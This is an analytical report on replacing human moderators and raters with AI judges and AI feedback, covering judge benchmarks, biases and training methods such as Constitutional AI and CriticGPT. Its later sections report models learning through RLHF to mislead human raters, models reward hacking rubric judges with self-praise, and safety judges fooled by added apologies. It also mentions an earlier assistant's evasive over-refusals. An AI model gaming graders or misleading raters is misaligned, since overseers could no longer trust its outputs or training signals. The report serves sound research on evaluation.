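Moderation can injure the people who do it, which is a good reason to automate some of it even if people are as accurate as machines. Moderators spend their days looking at murders, accidents and the abuse of children. The moderator whom Bloomberg calls Kevin took the job after YouTube recommended him videos of violent attacks by the militant group Boko Haram, because he wanted to spare other people from seeing them. He now screens TikTok videos from across sub-Saharan Africa. "We are depressed. Real depression," he said, and he planned to leave within the year.

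Automation has already reduced this exposure in some places. TikTok told Bloomberg that its moderators removed 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos as software took on more of them. Software can also help without replacing moderators' judgment, such as by showing upsetting videos in black and white, which researchers say is easier on moderators. Companies could also improve working conditions. Sama, Meta's longtime moderation contractor in Africa, paid its workers very little, and Harrison Dupré notes that critics have called it a "sweatshop".

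But models learn from human decisions, so somebody may still have to watch the videos. Kevin described answering yes-or-no questions about a recording of a violent assault, such as whether the blow had landed and whether there was blood. He believed that his answers were training his replacement. OpenAI, which offered GPT-4 partly as a relief for moderators, had itself relied on workers in Kenya to label offensive material. McKay mentions claims that the work traumatized them. People may still see far less of this material, because a few thousand labelled videos can train a model that checks millions. That depends on how often companies need fresh labels, and on whether the remaining moderators see mostly the worst cases.

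The harm to reviewers is a strong argument for automating the review of graphic violence and sexual abuse, perhaps even if accuracy falls slightly. Meta includes "repetitive reviews of graphic content" in the work it wants to give to AI. The harm is a much weaker argument for automating decisions about satire, political speech or an unfamiliar dialect. Reading those posts is less likely to injure anyone, and Meta's employees say the models handle them badly.

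## Model judges in place of human raters when AI systems are evaluated

Developers need to know whether a new model is better than the last one. Software can mark answers that are checkable, such as arithmetic or a program that has to pass tests. For years, people judged open-ended answers, such as a travel article or advice about a tenancy. Norman and colleagues now describe model judges as the dominant way to evaluate language models.

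Supporters of model judges have mostly argued that they cost less than human raters, and have cited human error as an additional reason. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, for example, Nitay Calderon and colleagues wrote that models don't get tired or misread guidelines, and that they sometimes outperform crowd workers. Much of the evidence comes from universities, and researchers often publish the human ratings, so outsiders can check it more easily than Meta's tests.

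### How a model judge scores an answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three formats for model judges. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a numerical score. In reference-guided grading, it also sees a correct answer to compare against. A developer can add a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge scores separately, such as whether, and how thoroughly, a legal analysis covers each step of the relevant test.

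The number of pairwise comparisons grows faster than the number of systems. Comparing every pair of 20 chatbots takes 190 judgments per question, while grading each chatbot separately takes 20. But a single grade may miss small differences between two answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected grades to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the developer changed the judge model.

How a model judge is prompted can matter as much as which model it is. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten maths questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It made this mistake in 6 trials when it had to reason step by step first, and in 3 when it had a reference answer. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems by itself, but the wrong answers misled it.

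### GPT-4 and MT-Bench

The same work made model judges respectable. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and collected about 3,000 expert votes on chatbots' answers. GPT-4's choices matched the experts' on more than 80% of the votes, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a model judge was a scalable way to approximate human preferences, which are "otherwise very expensive to obtain".

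That was an important finding in 2023, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was as accurate as the experts. Suppose one answer in each pair is truly better, and a person picks it 90% of the time. Two such people who make independent mistakes will agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that also agrees with one of them on 82% of pairs could be right 92% of the time, if it never makes the same mistakes as that person, or only 72% of the time, if it repeats all of that person's mistakes and adds its own. A perfect judge would agree with the person on 90% of pairs, only 8 percentage points more than the second person does.

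Norman and colleagues have since shown that agreement can be a poor measure of a judge's accuracy. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs have objectively correct labels. Guessing would score about 50% on JudgeBench.

| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
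| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |

On MT-Bench, all 21 judges scored between 79% and 85%. Llama cost less than a fifth as much per word read as Claude Opus, so a developer who relied on MT-Bench would probably have chosen Llama and ended up with a judge that gets a third of the harder cases wrong. The same result also counts in favour of the best judges, because a benchmark that can't separate Llama from Claude Opus can't show whether Claude Opus has become a better judge than the people whose votes it is meant to match.

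### Experts and crowd workers

How well a model judge agrees with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers had each scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, score the same summaries and calculated the correlation between its scores and each group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

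| Scores compared | Correlation, lowest to highest of the four criteria |
|---|---|
| Model and the three experts | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Model and the five crowd workers | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Experts and crowd workers | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One crowd worker and the other four | 0.61 to 0.63 |

With the same model and the same summaries, a firm could report respectable agreement with people or almost none, depending on whether it compared the model with experts or crowd workers. Larger models did not close this gap in Narayanan's tests. Average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest version of Qwen2.5 to 0.55 for the largest one tested, while agreement with the crowd workers stayed near zero.

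The crowd workers agreed with each other fairly well, so they weren't clicking at random. But their scores depended on which article a summary was about and hardly at all on which of the 16 systems had written it, so the scores were almost useless for ranking the systems. The choice of system explained about 1% of the variation in the crowd workers' scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts' scores.

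This is good evidence for the argument from human error, at least when the model is compared with crowd workers. The model's scores distinguished between systems and followed the experts' scores much better than the crowd's did. On three of the criteria, however, one expert's scores correlated with the other two experts' average at 0.72 to 0.93, well above the model's correlation. On relevance, the model and the lone expert tied at 0.59. The experts had an advantage because they saw each other's first scores before giving their final ones, while the crowd workers scored once and alone. Narayanan also cautions that the two groups measured different things and that nothing in the data proves the experts right.

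### When the people are too noisy to serve as a test

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) reached a more negative conclusion about model judges. They asked GPT-5.4 to analyse recent free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students then compared its reasoning with the court's own and scored how thoroughly it handled each of four legal steps. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did the same.

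The models agreed with each other much more than the students did. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. Like Cohen's kappa, this measure corrects for chance agreement, but it works for several raters and for graded scores. Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, from 0.16 for Claude to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues concluded that the judges were "reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation".

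The students' low agreement makes that conclusion doubtful. An average of three people's scores contains some of each person's noise, and no judge can predict noise. If R is the reliability of one rater, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

R<sub>k</sub> = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

Even a perfect judge could expect a correlation of at most the square root of R<sub>k</sub> with that average. If the students' alpha of 0.09 is treated as the reliability of one student, the average of all three has a reliability of 0.27 / 1.18, or about 0.23, and the ceiling is about 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is fairly good against that ceiling.

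A fairer test compares the models with a hypothetical fourth student. On the same assumptions, that student's scores would correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.14. All three models did at least slightly better, so on these figures a model would have been no worse a substitute than another law student.

The estimate is rough, and 0.09 may be too low, because alpha counts differences in strictness between students as disagreement and correlation does not. If one student's reliability were really 0.2, the ceiling would be 0.65 and a fourth student would reach 0.29, which only GPT-5.5 beat. Raina and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the students giving nearly everything a 4 or 5, and note that any two students were within a point of each other 87% of the time. That explanation also weakens the case against the models. If nearly every answer gets a 4 or 5, there is little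 variation for a judge to match, so even a good judge will have a low correlation with the students.

With 60 rated analyses from 22 cases, the study is probably too small and its human scores too noisy to show whether the students or the models judged better. Reassuringly, both ranked the three sets of instructions GPT-5.4 had worked under in the same order, so a developer who only wanted to choose the best set would have made the same choice with either.

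In other studies, model judges match human raters poorly even though the raters agree closely with one another. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people scored 300 answers, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.97, so a judge's correlation with them could have been close to 1. The two small judges reached only 0.28 and 0.34, and their scores were on average 23 and 10 points out of 100 higher than the people's. A low correlation with people is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also publish how well the people agreed with one another. Vendors who advertise their judges' agreement with people should publish that figure too.

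### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues designed their test to avoid this problem by giving each person the same task as the model. It works as follows:

1. Have at least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and have the model label them too.
2. Set one person aside. For each item, check how well the model's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how well the absent person's label matches them.
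3. Calculate the share of items on which the model matched at least as well as the absent person, and the share on which the person matched at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost. If it is, the model has beaten that person.
5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests at once. If the model beats at least half of them, it passes.

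Four trained people answered yes-or-no questions about how articles framed climate change. GPT-4o beat all four, and on 92% of items it matched the others at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator did. The 92% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the four people agreed with each other 79% of the time, and a model can tie on an item where everyone agrees by giving the obvious answer. Still, beating all four is a clear result for a task of this kind.

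On MT-Bench, the source of the claim that GPT-4 agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other, none of the six models beat any of the three experts. This doesn't show that the models were worse, because the comparison was imprecise. Each expert had labelled only about 82 items, and most items had only two human labels.

Calderon and colleagues recommend subtracting an allowance from the human's score, 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, since experts cost more. Suppose an expert matches the other experts at least as well as the model does on 85% of items, and the model matches them at least as well as the expert does on 70%. Given enough items, the model "beats" the expert, because 70% is more than 85% minus 20 points. An organisation may reasonably accept that trade to save money. But the result would support a claim about value for money, and it would be wrong to announce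 that the model had outperformed experts.

The test also can't detect mistakes that the human raters share. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels, the judge that does best always gives the majority's answer, even when the majority is wrong.

Omar and colleagues checked how much this matters using photographs whose correct labels were known. Individual people were right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the newer version of the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is encouraging, though recognising an object in a photograph is much less open to dispute than judging a chatbot's advice.

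Their results on other data varied more by task than by model. Every judge passed the test on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed it on hate speech, persuasiveness or signs of loneliness. People agreed closely about loneliness, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of three people with the best model reduced it to 0.61. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one of the prompts, while OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 models passed on about half of theirs. These figures are slightly inflated because trying several prompts gave each model several chances to pass. Two of the six authors work at Google, which makes Gemini, but anyone can run the test.

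Passing the test also means less when human raters barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it sometimes passed when agreement was lower. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below that threshold. Agreement among the law students in the human rights study was also below it, at 0.09.

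### Position, length and self-preference

Model judges have biases that a single agreement figure won't show. The best known is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. People have it too, but it is easy to measure in a model by asking the same question twice with the answers swapped. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with pairs of similar answers. GPT-4 picked the same answer both times in 65% of cases, and an early Claude model did so in 24%.

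Newer models still show position bias, but to very different degrees. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each, with ties not allowed. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Norman and colleagues instead measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was less than half a percentage point for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8 points for GPT-5.4 and 19 points for the small Qwen 3 8B. This measure can miss a judge whose verdicts often change with the order, if those changes favor the first and second positions equally.

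The same model can look fair in one test and badly biased in another, so a developer can't assume that a judge's published position bias will apply to a new task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from an even split in Norman and colleagues' test on chatbot answers. When *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries, its verdict on 908 pairs depended on the order of the answers. It chose the second answer both times in 794 of those pairs and the first both times in only one.

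The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This works, but if the judge's choice changes with the order on 53% of pairs, all of those pairs count as ties. Randomising the order needs only one judgment per pair and treats both systems equally, but it makes real differences look smaller. If the judge chooses by position alone on half the pairs, a system that should win 80% of the time will appear to win 65%.

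Length bias seems to have decreased more. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in different words, and GPT-3.5 and the early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, although they used only one set of instructions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of how verbose an answer was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. This suggests that the judges counted words, while people considered whether the words were needed. It doesn't show that the judges preferred long answers, because they were rating wordiness.

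Self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own answers, matters most when a developer supplies the judge. It is also the hardest of the three to measure, because a model that writes the best answers should rank them first. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and that the early Claude model gave itself a 25% higher one, but they had too little data to say whether this was bias.

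*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studies medical answers, uses a better method, comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give that answer. If a model ranks its answer second and the others rank it third on average, the gap is one place, however good the answer is. One weakness is that an outside judge that favours its own answer pushes the other answers down, which makes the models that wrote them look more self-preferring than they are. The study also repeats the comparison with scores, which avoids this problem because a high score for one answer doesn't force another's down. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes another approach, which uses tasks with checkable answers so that researchers can tell whether a judge favoured its own model family's answers because they were right.

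Findings are mixed on whether model judges favour their own outputs. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined models that handle images as well as text and found that each favoured its own outputs, Gemini 2.5 Pro fairly strongly and GPT-4o only slightly. Models in the Qwen family also tended to favour each other. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used three leading models to judge systems that included themselves and found no strong pattern of this kind. One possible reason is that deciding whether an answer is unsafe depends less on taste than deciding which answer is better written, but nobody seems to have tested that directly.

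### "Neither Valid nor Reliable?"

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest critique of model judges. It identifies four assumptions behind their use: that models can stand in for human judgment, are capable evaluators, scale, and save money. Its main objection is to the first. Researchers usually validate a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human scores, which helps only if the human scores measure the right thing.

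The people who rated the fluency of the summaries that Narayanan later used were told to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. They scored fluency from 1 to 5, with five summaries in front of them at once. Researchers who later tested model judges against those ratings gave the models different instructions. One group used a scale of 1 to 3 and its own definition of fluency. Another asked for one to five stars in one version and a score from 1 to 100 in another, and described one star as "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. Others gave no definition. A correlation between the models' scores and the people's would therefore compare answers to somewhat different questions.

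Chehbouni and colleagues also cite tests of safety judges, the models that classify a chatbot's output as harmful or harmless. In one test, small changes to harmful outputs led judges to pass up to 100% of them as harmless. In another, adding an apology could be enough to get a harmful output passed. A tired human rater might well miss some harmful outputs, but is unlikely to miss all of them because of an apology. A judge's miss rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how many bad answers will get through when someone is trying to get them past it.

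Some of the critique is out of date, since it lists mathematics and reasoning among models' inherent weaknesses and the best judges now get about 96% of JudgeBench right. Its point about human labels holds up better, but doesn't straightforwardly favour human raters. If people's ratings are too inconsistent to validate a model, they are also a poor basis for deciding which AI system is better, which is the first step of the argument from human error. The critique is instead a problem for the second step, the comparison of error rates, which depends on sound labels.

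Chehbouni and colleagues end by suggesting that the field stop relying on "interested companies" to evaluate the products they sell. Replacing model judges with people would not end that reliance. Their paper cites criticism that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which human users vote, gave companies such as Google and OpenAI more data than others and let companies choose which results to disclose.

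### OpenAI's GDPval grader

Companies with a stake in the result sometimes publish comparisons in which their own model judge does worse than human raters. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test built from real professional work, such as legal documents and sales presentations, in 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, which made the test expensive, so OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to do the grading and offered it to the public.

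The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A tie on one side and a preference on the other counted as half an agreement. Random verdicts would agree about 50% of the time, so the experts were about 21 points above chance and the grader about 16. OpenAI describes the grader as "only 5% below" the experts, but its agreement beyond chance was roughly a quarter lower than theirs.

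If every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and everyone's mistakes are independent, experts who agree 70.8% of the time would each be right about 82% of the time, and the grader about 74%. OpenAI had three experts grade each piece of work, and the majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. The grader's 5-point gap in agreement with one expert could therefore mean an 18-point gap in accuracy compared with the panel. These assumptions are crude, especially the first, because experts also judged style and layout, which may have no right answer.

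Patwardhan and colleagues also reported other results unfavourable to OpenAI. The grader agreed less with experts when grading work by capable OpenAI models, and the researchers linked this to evidence that models favour their own answers. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks. The researchers said the grader was not a full substitute for human experts and continued to recommend using them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the experts' judgments, ahead of GPT-5.

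OpenAI could be candid about this because the grader is free, so no sales depend on its beating experts. The admissions also make the rest of GDPval more believable. Still, buyers of moderation software rarely get this kind of information. The numbers are now out of date, since GPT-5 is more than a year old. A grader using a current model would probably do better, perhaps better than a single expert.

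### Who scores AI systems now

Many developers now use a mixture, in which people label a small sample of answers and a model judge labels a much larger one. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, from University College London and Google DeepMind, work on how to combine the two. The basic idea is to use the people's labels to measure the judge's errors and then correct for them:

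true failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate).

Suppose a model judge flags 20% of a chatbot's answers as failures. On a sample that people have also labelled, it misses 20% of real failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers. The chatbot's true failure rate is then about (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 14%. With few human labels, the estimates of the judge's two error rates are uncertain, so the corrected figure can vary widely from sample to sample. Shen and colleagues reduce this variation by restricting the estimated error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. In their tests, this cut the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also treated the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately.

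When a model judge scores most of the answers and people label only a small sample to correct it, the result depends on those people more than their share of the labels suggests. The sample removes the judge's errors only to the extent that the human labels are right, so a developer who saves money by using careless raters for it will correct a good judge towards bad labels. The sample also makes it possible to notice when the judge gets worse.

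When the judge is the developer's own model, the sample has to include answers from the model under test. Suppose the same judge misses 40% of failures, instead of 20%, when they come from a model in its own family. If 14% of that model's answers are failures, the judge will flag about 17%. A developer who corrects that figure using the error rates measured on other companies' models will report a failure rate of about 10%, nearly a third below the true rate, without falsifying anything.

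Using another company's model as the judge helps with self-preference, and Raina and colleagues added judges from Anthropic and DeepSeek for that reason. It doesn't help with mistakes that models from different companies share. For example, in the study of 25 models, judges' ratings of how a model behaved tended to match how that model described itself in a questionnaire, while people's ratings did not. Adding more judges or swapping the order of answers doesn't remove this pattern, and the length and formatting of the answers didn't explain it. A developer that used a panel of model judges to check its model's account of itself could therefore get a confirmation that human raters would not have given.

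A developer that controls the judge can choose it after seeing the results, or improve its systems until the judge rates them highly. OpenAI did a mild version of this on GDPval by having GPT-5 produce four attempts at a task and using a GPT-5 judge to pick the best. It then asked human experts whether the work had improved. The selection step and better instructions together raised the model's win rate by 5 percentage points. If GPT-5 had also done the final scoring, some of any gain could have come from work that GPT-5 rated highly and the experts did not. This problem is more serious when the judge's verdicts are used to train the model. Independent human scoring is most useful for a developer's most capable new model, because GDPval's grader agreed with experts least on the strongest OpenAI models.

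## AI feedback in place of human feedback when models are trained

A mistake in evaluation gives a developer a wrong number, but a mistake in training feedback changes the model itself. Developers have long relied on people for this feedback, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually works as follows:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
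2. A rater picks the better answer. The developer collects tens of thousands of such choices.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score. If two answers score a and b, it predicts that a rater would prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a − b)</sup>).
4. The first model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the first model towards answers that score well.

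AI feedback replaces the rater in step 2 with a language model that follows written instructions. Some developers also drop the reward model and have the language model score answers directly in step 4. Even with human raters, no person sees most of the answers used to train the model, because the reward model scores them.

Random errors by raters do less damage here than a shared bias. Suppose raters pick the better of two answers only 70% of the time, but their mistakes are random. With enough choices to learn from, the reward model will still score the better answer about 0.85 higher. Raters who are right 95% of the time would widen the gap to about 2.9, but the same answer would rank first. If raters instead tend to prefer whichever answer sounds more confident, extra data only teaches the reward model the same preference, and step 4 then produces a model that sounds confident. Evidence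 that raters share a bias is therefore a better reason to replace or help them than evidence that they disagree with each other, which is mainly a reason to buy more labels.

### The reasons Anthropic and Google gave

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, made AI feedback well known. It used a "constitution" of 16 short principles about avoiding harm. A model first criticized and rewrote its own harmful answers according to these principles, and Anthropic trained it on the rewritten versions. Then a model used the principles to choose the less harmful answer in each of many pairs. Anthropic trained the reward model on the resulting 182,831 comparisons, along with 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful answers were.

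Bai and colleagues gave four reasons for the method: to extend supervision to more capable systems, to stop the assistant giving evasive answers, to make the aims of training easier to inspect, and to change those aims without collecting new labels. Only the complaint about evasiveness comes close to a claim of human error. Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss sensitive subjects because crowd workers had rewarded it for refusing. But Anthropic had asked them to choose the more harmless answer, and a refusal is harmless, so the workers had probably followed their instructions well.

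In the new tests, Anthropic told raters to prefer an answer that engaged with the question over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The model trained on AI feedback was rated less harmful than the one trained on human feedback, but the human labels predated the new instructions. A fairer comparison would have used human labels collected under those instructions. Collecting them would have taken time, so the result supports Anthropic's claim about speed better than any claim about accuracy.

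Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained models on AI feedback and on human feedback, then had people judge the results. The first two rows below show how often people preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred | 63% | 64% |
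| Answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

Google's motive was cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human labels, and they didn't argue that people label badly. That argument would have been hard to make, because they also used human judgments to measure success. AI feedback clearly beat human feedback only on harmlessness, and that result has the same weakness as Anthropic's, because the human labels came from Anthropic's earlier dataset. The 12-point gap may partly reflect differences between the instructions Google gave its model and those Anthropic had given its workers.

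Later accounts sometimes list these reasons together. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends AI feedback where human labels are "scarce, costly, or inconsistent", but only inconsistency is a kind of human error. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives cost as the main limitation of human labels.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI cited human error in a study of a model it had trained to find mistakes in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared this model, CriticGPT, with contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes on a review and could run the code and look things up.

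Contractors inserted some of the bugs into ChatGPT's code, wrote a description of each, and checked that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The other bugs occurred naturally, in answers that a rater had already marked down for a clear fault. Contractors then rated critiques of the code without knowing whether a person or a model had written each critique.

On the inserted bugs, raters preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than people did. On the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 58% to 67%, converted from the 69% interval OpenAI gives). The inserted bugs favored CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on bugs of that kind, while the natural bugs favored people, because a person had already found every one. CriticGPT did better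 on both, so the choice of bugs is unlikely to explain the whole result.

CriticGPT also reported far more problems that didn't exist, and more trivial ones. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false claims. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments and less often added any. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented problems. But raters preferred the edited critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's own to unaided human ones.

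This supports using the critic to help raters, as OpenAI proposed, but the case for keeping the rater depends on how much harm an invented bug does. In training, an invented bug can lower the score of good code. McAleese and colleagues didn't know what balance between missed and invented bugs would produce the best model. They also didn't test whether a model trained with the critic's help wrote better code, because that would have cost too much.

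CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating, so the critique usually didn't persuade them. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first called flawless. The difference may come partly from CriticGPT picking out the worse answers and partly from contractors deferring to it.

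### When careful people can't tell

McAleese and colleagues introduced the study with the broader argument that models will eventually produce work that "even seasoned experts" can't reliably assess. If a wrong answer looks right to every available rater, training will reward it. Higher pay, shorter shifts and clearer instructions can reduce errors caused by fatigue or inconsistency, but they won't help a rater who lacks the ability to see the mistake.

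CriticGPT's success is weak evidence that people had reached that limit. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poorer results mainly to fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. A checklist might have helped with the first problem and more selective hiring with the second. The researchers thought some people could surely beat the critics. They also found that raters agreed more about critiques when they had a description of the bug, an improvement in task design that needs no AI judge.

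Other evidence shows that training can make a rater's job harder. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks before and after it went through RLHF. The model got no better at the tasks but got better at convincing people, who accepted wrong answers at a rate 24.1% higher on the reading questions and 18.3% higher on the programming tasks. They had only about three to ten minutes per answer, so the study can't show whether they lacked the ability to spot the errors or just the time. It does suggest that raters' error rates measured before a model is trained underestimate their error rates afterwards.

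OpenAI also tested its contractors on hard competition problems, which came closer to the limits of their ability. Contractors saw two programs, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. They did worse as the problems got harder, and an early critic model didn't help them significantly. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, and a single critique from a model of similar strength usually missed what was wrong with the failed attempts. Today's critics are much stronger, but they would also have to check much stronger models.

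If people can't judge an answer, a model may not be able to either. The argument from limits of ability strengthens step 1 of the argument from human error but makes step 2 harder to establish, because somebody has to know the right answers to show that the model judges better. Researchers can get around this by planting errors, as OpenAI did, or by using problems with hidden tests, but planted errors are limited to the kinds people can think of. Where a reliable automatic test exists, the developer can often use it as the reward instead of human or model judgments, but nobody has such a test for legal advice.

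The limit may also be further away than it sounds. People can often judge work they couldn't produce. For example, someone who can't write a program may be able to run it and see that it gives the wrong total. RLHF has always depended on answers being easier to judge than to write.

### Shared blind spots

A model judge may miss the mistakes that the trained model tends to make. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises this objection, and the model judges in the panels described earlier shared many errors. The problem is worse in training than in evaluation. The trained model isn't penalized for a mistake that the judge misses, so training doesn't discourage it. If the mistake also leads the judge to rate answers higher, perhaps because a false but tidy explanation reads better than a true but messy one, training will make it more common.

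In one experiment, Google trained a model on its own feedback, and people still preferred the result to the starting model 66% of the time. A model can evidently recognize some better answers than it usually writes. But all of that gain could have come from mistakes the model could already recognize, so the result doesn't show that its blind spots shrank.

Human raters share blind spots too, as Wen and colleagues found when a model learned to sound convincing to the people they tested. Combining human and AI feedback may therefore be better than choosing between them. The 2026 statistical review describes a way to correct many biased AI labels with a few good human ones. Lee and colleagues tried combining the two kinds of feedback and found no benefit over human feedback alone, though they thought other combinations might work. Any such method needs people to do better than the AI judge on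 the cases it gets wrong, but in Anthropic's approval study, people did worst on the commands that the classifier had missed.

Many developers now also give the judge information that the trained model lacks, such as an expert's list of what a good answer must contain.

### Models that learn to please the grader

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) describes rubric-based training as a standard method for tasks without checkable answers. Each prompt gets its own rubric. For a question about eviction, the rubric might require the answer to give the correct notice period and mention the tenant's right to appeal. A model judge scores each answer against the rubric, and that score becomes the reward. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained this way for long enough learns to satisfy the judge without writing better answers, a form of reward hacking.

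*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks down the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise,

where the bias includes a taste for long answers, flattery, and answers that certify their own correctness. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term.

A simplified example shows why this tends to happen late in training. Suppose the true quality of the answers to a prompt at first has a standard deviation of 1, and the boost they get from the judge's bias has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two are independent and normally distributed, and noise is negligible, then 80% of the gain in score from favouring high-scoring answers is real improvement (1² / (1² + 0.5²)). Once the model writes mostly good answers, the standard deviation of their true quality might fall to 0.25. Only 20% of any further gain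 is then real, although the judge is no more biased than before.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) searched for answers that claimed to be correct or to meet the rubric, and had a model grade them again with instructions to give no credit for the claims alone. The rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, though the second grader was also a model and may have been too harsh. At one point in training, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. The rubric could no longer distinguish between those answers, so any remaining preference came from other parts of the reward, such as penalties for length.

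Two methods make cheating harder. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on a fixed set. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates cheating by a model, then repairs the rubric before training starts. Both methods are useful, but a model could still cheat in ways the simulation didn't cover. A person who read a sample of the highest-scoring answers would probably notice that many contained self-praise.

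These failures don't show that human feedback would have worked better, because none of these comparisons trained a second model on human ratings of the same tasks. Wen and colleagues found that models can learn to fool people too. The failures do undermine the idea that replacing tired human raters with a grader that doesn't tire solves the problem, since that grader will also reward the same trick every time.

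### What labs still pay people for

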